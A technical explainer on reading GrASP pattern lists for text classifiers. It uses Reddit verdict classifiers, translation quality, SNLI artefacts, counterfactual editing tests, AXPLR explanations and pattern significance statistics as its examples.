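| Entropy of the labels (bits) | 0.84 | 0.99 |
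| Share of entropy removed | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Precision for the favourable class | 0.781 | 0.690 |
| Lift | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| Favourable share of posts without the pattern | 70% | 48% |
| Odds ratio | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The score is six times higher for the predicted labels. Some of the difference arises because the predicted classes are closer to equal in size, which leaves more uncertainty to remove. After normalisation, the pattern still removes about five times as large a share of the uncertainty. As another check, if the odds ratio had stayed at 1.5 while the favourable share fell to 56%, the score would have risen only to about 0.007.

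The researchers drew a separate random sample for each run, so the pattern matches 1,846 posts in one and 1,867 in the other. Chance differences between the samples are too small to explain the result, because the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 1.3 to 1.7 for the true labels and 2.1 to 2.7 for the predicted labels.

Precision moves the other way, from 0.781 to 0.690. The lift still rises because the base rate falls by more than the precision does. Precision is therefore a poor basis for comparing two runs unless their base rates are the same. Here, precision alone would wrongly suggest that parents have less influence on the classifier than on the forum. For the pattern of words meaning a mother, precision also falls, from 0.803 to 0.739, while lift rises from 1.10 to 1.32.

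### Are the predicted classes "more consistent"?

Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that the classes BERT assigned are "more consistent than actual classes". In one sense this must be true, because a trained classifier always gives the same text the same label, while a verdict on the forum depends partly on who happened to comment and vote. No pattern in the post can account for that part of the verdict.

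Among the true labels, 78% of posts that mention a parent are favourable, compared with 70% of the others, a gap of 8 percentage points. If the classifier, with 62% recall for each class, made its errors without regard to whether a post mentioned a parent, the gap in its predictions would be about 2 points, and the score would drop to roughly 0.0003 bits. The actual gap in the predictions is 21 points. This suggests that the classifier favours posts that mention a parent, or posts with some other feature that tends to accompany such mentions, more than the true labels justify.

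One possible cause is that a classifier has to give a yes-or-no answer. After reweighting, each unfavourable post counts 2.7 times, so favourable posts carry 57% of the weight among posts that mention a parent and 46% among the rest. A classifier that used only this pattern would therefore do best by calling every post that mentions a parent favourable and every other post unfavourable. The pattern would then score 0.95 bits against the predictions, although it scores 0.005 against the verdicts. The classifier would apply the same rule to every post and would be right on 48% of posts that are not reweighted.

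The model may also have learned to give the words too much weight, a problem called bias amplification. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) shows that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can overestimate the importance of weakly predictive features when there is too little training data. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) suggests that predictions exaggerate group differences mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class. That fits the Reddit classifier, since a mention of a parent is easier to recognise than the verdict.

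The published counts are not enough to separate these two causes, but the classifier's probabilities could be. In the reweighted data, the gap between posts with and without a parent is about 10 points. If the average predicted probability also differed by about 10 points, the yes-or-no cut-off would account for the rest of the 21-point gap. If it differed by nearly 21, the exaggeration would already be present in the model's probabilities.

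Whether this counts as amplification depends on the definition. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which concerns the automated scoring of English learners, takes the gap between two groups in the predictions and subtracts the gap in the labels. For parents, that gives 13 points, of which about 2 would arise from the change in class balance alone. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which counts a finding as amplification only if the difference in the model is in the opposite direction to the difference in the data. By that definition, the classifier inherited the association from the data, because mentioning a parent goes with a favourable label in both the data and the predictions.

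"More consistent" is therefore a fair but incomplete description, because a classifier that exaggerates a weak tendency would produce the same higher scores. Even the highest-scoring pattern removes only 3% of the uncertainty about the predictions, so a reader who knows the list of patterns still knows little about how the classifier will label a given post.

### Patterns missing from one list

The word "edit" is near the top of the list for true labels but absent from the published rows for predicted labels. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues conclude that BERT did not learn the word's association with unfavourable verdicts. They suggest that BERT may have learned no positive or negative meaning for it from general text.

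The published part of the predicted list has only five rows, and the lowest score is 0.016, more than three times the score of "edit" among the true labels. If the classifier called 41% of posts with "edit" favourable and 59% of the others, the gap would be 18 points, nearly twice the gap in the verdicts, but "edit" would score only about 0.014. BERT could therefore have exaggerated the association considerably without "edit" appearing in those rows. The word's counts among the predictions would show whether BERT did this, but the researchers did not publish them.

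The suggested explanation is also doubtful because "parent" has no obvious positive or negative meaning either, yet BERT's predictions follow it closely. If "edit" was as common in the training posts as in the sample, about 13,500 training posts contained it, which is plenty for BERT to learn an association.

If the classifier does ignore the word, a more likely reason is that the word was often missing from its input. BERT read only the first 512 tokens of each post, where a token is a word or part of one. In the collection that Alhassan and colleagues made, the average post has 368 words, and at least a quarter of posts are too long for such a model. People usually put an edit note at the end of a post, so truncation would remove it from a long post. This is an inference, since the study gives no figures for where the word occurs. Truncation would also only weaken the association, because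 the classifier could still read the notes in shorter posts.

Absence from the true-label list is better evidence, because Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues report that no pattern there scored above 0.005. Three patterns appear only among the published rows for predicted labels:

| Pattern | Predicted favourable | Predicted unfavourable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A type of "not", closely followed by "wanting" | 364 | 62 | 0.026 |
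| A type of female | 945 | 1,085 | 0.018 |
| The word "dad" | 466 | 153 | 0.016 |

The classifier labelled 47% of posts with a word for a woman or girl as favourable, compared with 63% of the others, a gap of 16 points. If the gap in the verdicts were more than about 8 points, a pattern this common would have scored above 0.005 and led the list. It did not, so unless the greedy search missed it, the gap in the predictions is at least twice as wide as the gap in the verdicts.

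Its direction may come from the data. O'Brien compared posts that mentioned a mother, a father, a male partner or a female partner, and only those with a female partner were more likely to have an unfavourable verdict. She guesses that women may be especially likely to question themselves after being assertive with a partner, but calls this unsubstantiated. If she is right, "wife" or "girlfriend" would partly indicate that the author is male. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) has since compared language models' verdicts on posts from the forum with the genders swapped, which is a more direct test of whether gender matters.

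The two published lists for comments share only one pattern, the word "nta", a verdict tag that the researchers' clean-up missed. It matches 61 comments in the true-label sample and 71 in the predicted-label sample. Every match is favourable in both samples, but the score rises from 0.007 to 0.009. Nearly all of that rise comes from the ten extra matches, which result from drawing two different samples. The comment classifier was right 86% of the time, so one would expect its list to be closer to the true-label list than the post classifier's was, but one shared pattern in the published lists is not enough to tell whether it is.

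### Where a translation program does well

A third option is to label each text by whether a model did well or badly on it. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did this when they compared the best and worst quarters of a set of English-to-German translations. The base rate was 50%. The 60 precise patterns for good translations had lifts of at least 1.6, and the 16 patterns for bad ones had lifts above 1.2.

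Many of the 60 patterns pick out software instructions by matching the sign ">", the words "click" and "select", or any verb of choosing. Each pattern matched 5% to 35% of the good translations. The researchers suggest that a company could send sentences of this kind to the program and leave the rest to human translators.

For that purpose, the precision is too high because it ignores the middle half of the sentences. For example, a pattern that matches 35% of the best quarter with a precision of 80% also matches 8.75% of the worst quarter. If it matched the middle half at a rate halfway between the two, only 40% of all its matches would be in the best quarter. That is still 1.6 times the base rate, which is now 25%.

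What counts as "good" also depends on how the translations were scored. The data come from a public competition, and *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Tasks on Quality Estimation* (Fonseca, Yankovskaya and colleagues, 2019) defines the score as the number of edits needed to fix a translation, divided by its length. The average for the 13,442 training sentences was 0.15. A 20-word translation that dropped the word "not" would need one edit and score 0.05, better than average, even though it would mean the opposite of the original. The patterns therefore describe where the program's output needed little correction, which may differ from where it is safe to use.

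It is also unclear how much the patterns reflect this particular translation program rather than the text. The patterns for bad translations included forms of the verb "be" and strings such as "new blog entry", both of which earlier research had found difficult for translation systems. Software instructions may be easy for any system. Running GrASP on a second program's translations of the same sentences would help separate the first program's strengths from the difficulty of the text.

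Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues say that the sentences came from two fields, reviews and information technology. This claim is plainly about the data, but the competition's organisers, Fonseca and colleagues, describe the English-German set as information technology only and say that the Amazon product texts belonged to a separate English-French set. The competition's web page, *Shared Task* (2019), mentions both fields in its general introduction, which may explain the confusion. The patterns support the narrower finding that the collection contains many software instructions, which would be true whichever program had translated it.

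### Running both sets of labels on the same texts

The Reddit lists leave several questions open because the two runs used different posts and the published rows cover only a few patterns.

1. Choose texts that the classifier did not see in training, where its labels are not influenced by having seen the answers. Cut each text to the part that the classifier reads, so that GrASP cannot find words the classifier never received.
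2. Record the true label, the predicted label and the predicted probability for every text.
3. Run GrASP once with each set of labels, using the same settings, and merge the two lists of patterns.
4. Count every pattern in the merged list against both sets of labels, including patterns that only one run found. The library can record which patterns each text matches, so this takes no further search. For the Reddit posts, it would have supplied the missing figures for "edit".
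5. For each pattern, compare the odds ratios under the two sets of labels. Raw scores and precision also change with the base rate.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the texts, with replacement, and recalculating the difference between the odds ratios each time. If the differences are nearly all on one side of zero, chance is an unlikely explanation.
7. Read the texts where the two labels disagree. *BRIDGE the Gap* separates the low-scoring answers that a model marks up from the high-scoring ones that it marks down, and does so for each group. For Reddit, the same split would show whether the classifier excuses people who quarrel with their parents or is too hard on everyone else.

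The comparison in step 5 has a few typical outcomes:

| Association in the true labels | Association in the predicted labels | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Present | About as strong | The classifier reproduces the association, perhaps by way of other words in the same texts |
| Present | Stronger, in the same direction | The classifier exaggerates the association, or its yes-or-no cut-off does |
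| Present | Weak or absent | The classifier did not learn the association, or could not read the relevant words |
| Absent | Present | The classifier may have learned something from its training texts that does not hold in these ones |
| Present | Present, in the opposite direction | The classifier's errors are concentrated in texts with the pattern, and those texts are the ones to read first |

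## Does the classifier rely on the patterns?

To find out whether the classifier relies on a pattern, someone has to change the pattern in the texts and see whether the predictions change. A high score is not enough, even if it was computed from predicted labels, because the pattern may only occur alongside whatever the classifier responds to.

### A word the classifier ignores

Suppose a spam classifier's only rule is to mark messages that contain a phone number as spam. Of 1,000 messages, 200 contain a phone number. The word "prize" occurs in 120 messages, and 110 of those also contain a phone number.

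| | Predicted spam | Predicted legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "prize" | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Does not contain "prize" | 90 | 790 | 880 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

"Prize" has a precision of 91.7% for predicted spam, compared with a base rate of 20%. Its information gain is 0.253 bits, or 35% of the entropy of the predictions, far more than for any pattern on the Reddit posts. But deleting "prize" from all 120 messages would change no predictions, because the phone numbers would still be there, and deleting those would change all 200 spam predictions.

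GrASP could find the real cause in this example because it has an attribute for numbers. If the classifier responded to message length instead, the list would contain only patterns that happen to be common in long messages. The library's built-in attributes describe single words, so no pattern made from them can express length.

A classifier can also rely on a word that has no information gain. In the earlier example of four equally common reviews ("good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad"), the word "not" scores zero. A classifier that got all four right would still change its answer if someone deleted "not".

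### Testing a pattern by editing texts

The test compares the classifier's predictions before and after an edit:

1. Collect texts that match the pattern and that the classifier did not see in training. Record the predicted label and the predicted probability for each. The probability is needed because a fall from 0.97 to 0.60 leaves the label unchanged.
2. Replace the matching words with others that fit the context. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, suggest using a masked language model, which fills a gap in a sentence with likely words. Check that the new text no longer matches. Changing "mother" to "father", for example, leaves a text that still matches "a type of parent".
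3. Read a sample of the edited texts to make sure that they still make sense.
4. Run the classifier again. Count how many labels changed and note the direction. If the pattern pushes predictions towards spam, replacing it should mostly lower the probability of spam.
5. Go back to the original texts and make a random edit of the same size in each, replacing the same number of words of the same parts of speech elsewhere in the text. If editing the pattern changes 9% of the labels and random edits change 8%, the pattern has little effect of its own.
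6. Insert the pattern into texts that lack it. A classifier may need a pattern to reach a prediction without the pattern being enough to produce that prediction elsewhere.

One replacement may be unusual by chance, so it is better to try several for each text and average the results.

### What the test can get wrong

Deleting words often leaves a text unlike any in the classifier's training data. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that the result may then reflect how much the classifier used the deleted words, or just how it behaves on strange input. Replacing words reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, decided against replacing words automatically because most of the resulting texts would have been nonsense. They instead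 gave their models single words as the whole input, and acknowledge that this may not show how a model treats the same words in context.

Redundant cues can make a pattern look unused when the classifier does rely on it. Suppose the spam classifier marked a message as spam if it contained either a phone number or "prize". It would then predict spam for 210 of the 1,000 messages:

| Edit | Spam predictions that change |
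|---|---|
| Delete "prize" | 10 |
| Delete the phone numbers | 90 |
| Delete both | 210 |

In 110 messages, each cue is enough by itself, so deleting just one has no effect. Testing the patterns one at a time would show an effect on only 100 of the 210 predictions. Patterns that often occur in the same texts therefore need to be edited together as well as separately.

An edit can also change what the text means. If "my mother" becomes "my neighbour" in a Reddit post about a quarrel, readers might reasonably reach a different verdict. A changed prediction would show that the classifier uses the word, but not that it is wrong to do so. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) separates two kinds of test for this reason. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the label, so the prediction should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest edit that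 changes the true label, so the prediction should change too.

### Clues in the SNLI dataset

A pattern can be in the data without the classifier using it. Researchers have studied this difference most closely in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another sentence, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 such pairs. Paid workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

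Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common class, even though the task should require reading the premise.

The workers' shortcuts had left clues in the hypotheses. To contradict a caption, they often added "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. The word "cat" also signalled contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors", perhaps prompted by the example in their instructions, "There are animals outdoors". Such clues are called artefacts: features that correlate with a class in a dataset but are irrelevant to what the class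 means.

No single word accounts for the 67%. Of the five words most typical of contradictions, the most frequent appeared in only 3.2% of contradictions. Length was also a clue, since half of the neutral hypotheses had nine words or more, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ran GrASP on 10,000 entailed and 10,000 contradicting hypotheses and found broader patterns of the same kind. A noun followed by a form of "be" and then a word meaning "outside" had a precision of 97% for entailment, against a base rate of 50%. This pattern covers both "outside" and "outdoors", which the earlier study had listed separately. Another pattern groups "lunch", "pizza", "dessert" and "picnic" as kinds of food. Verbs with negative sentiment, such as "attack", "stole" and "fell", had a precision of 75.7% for contradiction.

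These results come from the true labels, so they describe the dataset. The hypothesis-only classifier does rely on the clues, since it has nothing else to use, but that doesn't show that a classifier that also receives the premise relies on them.

Machine-written data has similar clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT model trained only on SNLI hypotheses was right 72% of the time on SNLI and 88% of the time on examples written by GPT-4. So the clues people left in SNLI predicted the labels of the GPT-4 examples even better than they predicted SNLI's own labels.

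A dataset can also pass this check and still contain artefacts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) constructs an extreme case by replacing every premise with the name of the correct label. A hypothesis-only model could do no better than chance, but a model given the premise could read the label there without understanding anything.

### Do models that read both sentences use the clues?

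Gururangan and colleagues concluded that full models rely heavily on the clues. They split the test examples into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models was right on 93.4% of the easy examples and 72.7% of the hard ones. This gap suggests that the models use the clues, but hard examples may be hard for other reasons too. The best model must also have used more than the hypothesis-only classifier's clues, because otherwise it would have got nearly all the hard examples wrong.

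Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this directly by editing premises. They used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. RoBERTa was right on 70% of SNLI examples with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They chose examples where simple models could get the answer from superficial clues, and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise contradicted this because she was walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox was carrying her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

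On the 300 edited SNLI examples, a model that relied on clues in the hypothesis would have kept its old answer and been wrong. RoBERTa was right on about 73% of them, while a model that only counted words and short phrases was right on 16%. When the answer changed from neutral to entailment, however, RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time, although the paper describes its accuracy as consistently above 70%. RoBERTa could use the premise to override the clues in most cases, but not all.

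Elazar and colleagues automated a similar test to apply it to ten datasets. They took sentence pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen example. The two sentences were then usually unrelated, so the model should have changed its answer to neutral. If it didn't, it had probably ignored the premise. They found that how much a model relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. With more worked examples in its instructions, GPT-3 became more accurate but less likely to change its answer when the premise changed. A model with better test accuracy may therefore still be using shortcuts.

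Weak clues can also affect a classifier's output. Gardner and colleagues gave ALBERT one word at a time as its entire input, using the 50 words most associated with each SNLI class and the 50 least associated. On average, ALBERT gave the class a higher probability for the most associated words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. These differences show that the model had learned the associations, though other words in a real sentence could outweigh them.

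The models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures should not be applied to current models. The method still works for any classifier that someone can run on edited texts.

### Removing suspicious texts from 20Newsgroups

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tried to show that removing artefacts improves a classifier. They used part of 20Newsgroups, where the task was to tell posts in a Christianity group from posts about atheism or religion in general. After balancing the classes, they found 133 patterns with a precision of at least 75%. They read these patterns and marked 40 as irrelevant to the topic, including names ("Keith", "Mozumder"), general words ("cheers", "recent") and strings of punctuation.

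They removed every training post that matched any of the 40 patterns and trained a neural network on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on a random sample of the original posts with the same number in each class. They repeated this five times.

| Test data | Accuracy, random sample | Accuracy, suspicious posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 20Newsgroups | 0.810 ± 0.03 | 0.800 ± 0.01 |
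| A separate religion dataset | 0.674 ± 0.03 | 0.725 ± 0.06 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. The gain of 5.1 percentage points on the separate dataset would be expected if the artefacts had been misleading the network. But with only five runs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about −2 to +12 points, so it could be due to chance.

The list of 40 patterns is good evidence about the data. For example, a frequent writer's surname predicts the label, even though it has nothing to do with the difference between Christianity and atheism. The experiment is much weaker evidence about which patterns the network used. All the matching posts were removed at once, so a single pattern could account for the whole gain.

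Removing a post that contains a pattern also removes the rest of its text. Taking out posts that mention "Keith" may take out most of one person's arguments and favourite expressions, any of which could have misled the network. To identify the pattern responsible, the researchers could have masked only the matching words, one pattern at a time, and trained a new network after each change. They could also have applied the editing test to the original network without retraining it.

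Removing texts can create new artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if we deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a clue for those classes. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues more broadly that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in place, while too much discards useful information.

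### When is a correlation spurious?

The researchers decided which of the 133 patterns were irrelevant by reading them. Gardner and colleagues propose a rule that needs no such judgement. They argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Under their rule, even the correlation between "amazing" and a review's label is spurious, because the word can be sarcastic or negated, and a competent reader would not judge the review by that word alone.

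Under this rule, finding artefacts is a matter of statistics. If *p̂* is the share of a word's *n* occurrences that have a given label and *p*₀ is the share expected without any association, the test is:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

The word "edit" has a *z* of −5.4 for the favourable class of the Reddit posts, so it is clearly an artefact by this standard.

Because *z* grows with the amount of data, almost every word would fail the test in a large enough collection. The test would then be little help in choosing which patterns to worry about.

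Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the rule treats very different correlations alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. If someone changes "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing", the review is still positive, but if they change it to "the pizza was greasy", it is no longer positive, because the label depends on the adjective and not on the food.

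Eisenstein's model of simple reviews shows that correlation and dependence can each occur without the other. If 75% of pizza reviews are positive and 75% of sushi reviews are negative, with equal numbers of each, the word "pizza" has an information gain of 0.189 bits, but swapping one food for the other never changes the sentiment. If negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews and the adjectives are balanced to match, neither correlates with the label by itself, although changing either one reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone cannot identify the harmful correlations. Someone who knows the task well enough has to say what the label should depend on.

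Joshi and colleagues express this as two probabilities. The probability of necessity is how likely the true label is to change if a feature is replaced. The probability of sufficiency is how likely the label is to appear if the feature is added to a text with a different label. A film director's name scores low on both, so a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a classifier should use it together with the words around it.

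In the editing test, the classifier has a fault if replacing a director's name changes its prediction, but it may be working properly if the prediction changes when "not" is removed. Testing whether it relies on "not" too much requires texts that contain the word but have different labels, and those texts will also differ in other ways.

Joshi and colleagues show how much this can matter with another clue, the word overlap between premise and hypothesis. High overlap often accompanies entailment, so they looked at pairs with high overlap but no entailment. RoBERTa was right on 93.6% of such pairs from an ordinary dataset, but only 56.2% of those from a specially constructed test. The constructed pairs also involved grammar that was rare in the training data, such as the passive, so overlap alone does not explain the lower figure.

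For GrASP lists, Eisenstein's position is more useful. A statistical test can find associations, but deciding whether a classifier ought to use them requires knowledge of the task. It is fairly clear that a classifier shouldn't use "edit", since the word itself has no bearing on who was at fault in a quarrel. "A type of parent" is less clear, because people may owe their parents something they don't owe a flatmate.

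### When the patterns are the model's own features

A logistic regression trained on GrASP patterns uses them, and its weights are visible. But reading the patterns one at a time can give the wrong reason for a prediction. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni illustrate this with the earlier restaurant review, "nothing better than hot sausages", whose weights total 0.3, which makes the prediction positive.

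The pattern for a positive word, which matches "better", has the largest weight, +1.2, so a list sorted by weight would give "better" as the main reason for the positive prediction. But "better" also completes the pattern "nothing" followed by a positive word, which has a weight of −0.9. Removing "better" would remove both weights and lower the total by only 0.3, to zero. Removing "nothing" would raise the total to 1.6 and the probability of a positive review from 0.57 to 0.83.

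The three patterns that match "nothing better" add up to −0.1, so "hot sausages" is what makes the prediction positive.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's remedy, AXPLR, combines related patterns before showing them. It treats each matching pattern as an argument for one of the classes, with the size of its weight as its initial strength. Two patterns are related if every text that matches one must also match the other. For example, any text that matches "nothing" followed by a positive word also matches both "nothing" and "a positive word". Related patterns support each other if they favour the same class and attack each other if they don't. An argument's strength is its initial strength, plus the strength of its supporters, minus the strength of its attackers. If an argument affects several others, AXPLR divides its strength equally among them.

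The calculation can run in either direction. In the bottom-up version, general patterns affect the strength of specific ones. "Nothing" supports the longer pattern and the positive word attacks it, so the longer pattern's strength for the negative class becomes 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.1. In the top-down version, half of the longer pattern's 0.9 goes to each of the two general patterns.

| Pattern | Learned weight | Bottom-up | Top-down |
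|---|---|---|---|
| A positive word | +1.2 | merged | +0.75 |
| "hot" followed by "sausages" | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| "nothing" | −0.4 | merged | −0.85 |
| "nothing" followed by a positive word | −0.9 | −0.1 | merged |
| Constant | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Both versions always give the same total as the regression, and therefore the same prediction, but they can explain it differently. Bottom-up ranks "hot sausages" as the main reason for the positive prediction, while top-down still ranks the positive word first. The regression itself does not contain these strengths, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe the equal division as an assumption. In this example, the bottom-up figures are closer to what the editing test would show, because removing "nothing better" would change the total by exactly 0.1.

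### Two experiments with people

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni first tested whether the combined strengths agree with human judgement better than the plain weights do. They took 500 Amazon clothing reviews that the regression had classified with a probability above 0.9. Five paid raters judged each pattern or matched phrase on a five-point scale, according to whether it was evidence for a positive or a negative review. The table shows the correlation between the average rating and the explanation's score, where 1 is perfect agreement.

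| Explanation | Patterns described in words | Matched phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 0.503 | 0.529 |
| Bottom-up strengths | 0.599 | 0.634 |
| Top-down strengths | 0.632 | 0.688 |

When the researchers kept the same patterns but used their original weights, the correlations were between 0.42 and 0.49, so the improvement does not come simply from showing fewer patterns. They repeated the experiment with SMS messages, but the raters hardly agreed with one another, since a word like "call" is common in both spam and ordinary messages, so those results are weak evidence about the explanations.

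This experiment measured plausibility. The top-down strengths agreed best with the raters, but in the sausage example they are further from the effect of removing the words. Agreement with raters is therefore not a safe way to choose the version that best reflects what the regression relies on.

The other experiment tested whether explanations help people tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task they find difficult. One hundred people each judged ten reviews, studied ten more with the correct answers and explanations, and then judged the original ten again, first without help and then with explanations beside the text. Each person saw one of four kinds of explanation, with 25 people per kind. One kind came from a support vector machine that used single words, and the other three came from the pattern-based regression. Of these three, shallow AXPLR showed only the main arguments,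 while deep AXPLR also let people open each argument to see the patterns behind it.

| Explanation | Before the tutorial (of 10) | After it, without help | After it, with explanations | The model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 5.68 | 5.12 | 6.56 | 9.40 |
| Plain pattern weights | 5.64 | 5.68 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| Shallow AXPLR | 5.40 | 5.60 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| Deep AXPLR | 5.24 | 5.44 | 6.76 | 8.20 |

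The tutorial alone made no significant difference. Showing the explanations beside the text did, but no kind of explanation was significantly better than another. Even with help, people did worse than the models, so they would have scored higher by copying the models' answers. Some may have tried to infer those answers from the explanations, which left out the prediction but coloured the evidence for each class. One participant reported judging a review fake "if it has more red than green".

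## Can each line of a pattern list be taken at face value?

Not every line can be taken at face value, because a pattern can reach the list by luck and its printed name can misdescribe the words it matches. In the true-label list for Reddit posts, the pattern printed as "a type of religious, closely followed by a type of jurisprudence" may be there by luck and is certainly misnamed. It matches 28 of the 5,000 posts, all of them favourable, so its precision is 1.000. Its score is 0.003 bits.

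The example posts that Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues print for this row are about mothers-in-law and sisters-in-law, so earlier sections called it the in-law pattern. Taken literally, the row would instead mean that people who write about religion and law always get a favourable verdict.

### Could 28 out of 28 be luck?

If the pattern has nothing to do with the verdict, each matching post has a 73% chance of being favourable, and the chance that all 28 are favourable is 0.73²⁸, or about 0.00015 (1 in 6,700). A result this unlikely would be strong evidence of a link if someone had chosen the pattern in advance.

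But GrASP chose this pattern from many candidates. With the default settings, it can score up to 20,000 new patterns in each round. If all 20,000 were unrelated to the verdict and each matched 28 posts, about three would match only favourable posts by luck.

This figure is rough because real candidates match different numbers of posts. A meaningless pattern with 10 matches has a 4% chance of a perfect record, while one with 50 matches has about a 1 in 7 million chance. Some candidates are also truly related to the verdict. The calculation also treats posts as independent, so it overcounts the evidence from two posts about the same quarrel. Overlap between candidates doesn't change the average number of meaningless patterns with perfect records, but it makes them tend to appear together.

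A precision of 1.000 means little without the number of matches. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) gives an extreme example with 1,000 imaginary patients, 30% of whom have heart disease. Only one patient takes pine bark extract, and that patient is healthy. The rule "pine bark extract, therefore no heart disease" has perfect precision and the highest possible lift, but a randomly chosen patient has a 70% chance of being healthy anyway.

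In the Reddit comments, the word "contact" has a perfect record that is much less likely to be due to chance. It matches 68 favourable comments and no unfavourable ones. Since 66% of all the comments are favourable, the chance that 68 comments picked at random would all be favourable is about 5 in 10 trillion. Even a search through 80,000 meaningless patterns would almost never find one with such a record.

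The in-law pattern's 28 out of 28 might also partly reflect a broader pattern, since about 78% of posts that mention a parent are favourable. If posts about in-laws were favourable at the same rate, the probability of 28 out of 28 would be about 1 in 1,000, nearly seven times the earlier figure. Hämäläinen and Webb point out that specific patterns often inherit an association from a more general pattern, even when the added detail contributes nothing.

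### Why a tiny score can be secure

The word "edit" has a precision of only 0.649 and a score of 0.005 bits, but it is much less likely than the in-law pattern to be due to chance. This follows from a direct link between information gain and a standard statistical test.

The test compares two ways of predicting the verdicts. One gives every post the same probability of being favourable. The other uses one probability for posts that match the pattern and another for the rest. Encoding the verdicts of *N* posts takes *N* × H(all posts) bits under the first, and *N* times the average entropy after the split under the second. The difference is *N* × IG bits, where IG is the information gain. Statisticians use natural logarithms, which means multiplying by ln 2, and then double the result because it follows a known distribution when the pattern and the class are unrelated:

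G = 2 × *N* × ln 2 × IG ≈ 1.386 × *N* × IG

Hämäläinen and Webb give the same relationship in terms of mutual information, which equals information gain for a pattern and a class. G, the log-likelihood ratio, follows the same distribution as the chi-square statistic in large samples.

For a score of 0.005 in 5,000 texts, G is 34.7, close to the chi-square value of 35 given earlier for "edit". An unrelated pattern would exceed that about four times in a billion. The same score can be much weaker or stronger evidence in collections of other sizes:

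| Texts | G for a score of 0.005 | Probability of a G this large by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.5 | 6% |
| 5,000 | 34.7 | 4 in a billion |
| 80,500 | 558 | practically zero |

A score of 0.005 is tiny in all three collections because the pattern removes very little uncertainty about any one text. A larger collection only makes it more certain that the association exists.

G is less reliable for rare patterns. The in-law pattern has an unrounded score of about 0.0026, which makes G 17.7 and implies a probability of 0.000013 for an association this strong in the favourable direction. The chi-square statistic implies 0.0006. Fisher's exact test, which Hämäläinen and Webb recommend as a first choice, needs no such approximation. It asks how often 28 posts drawn at random from these 5,000 would all be favourable:

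(3650/5000) × (3649/4999) × … × (3623/4973) = 0.000145

So G makes this pattern look about eleven times more secure than it is, while chi-square makes it look about four times less secure.

### Correcting for the size of the search

If someone tests 10,000 meaningless patterns and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, about 500 will pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. Four rounds of growth with 20,000 candidates each make 80,000 tests, so each pattern would need a p-value below 0.05 / 80,000, or about 6 in 10 million. With 5,000 texts, a pattern needs a score of at least about 0.0036 to meet that threshold. Of the five published patterns for the posts' true labels, only the in-law pattern fails.

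No pattern with so few favourable matches could have passed. At a base rate of 73%, a pattern needs at least 46 matches, all favourable, to get below the threshold. For the unfavourable class, 11 are enough, because a run of unfavourable posts is much less likely by chance. Hämäläinen and Webb call a pattern "untestable" if it could not be significant even with all its matches in one class. The LAMP method leaves such patterns out when counting tests, which makes the correction milder for the rest.

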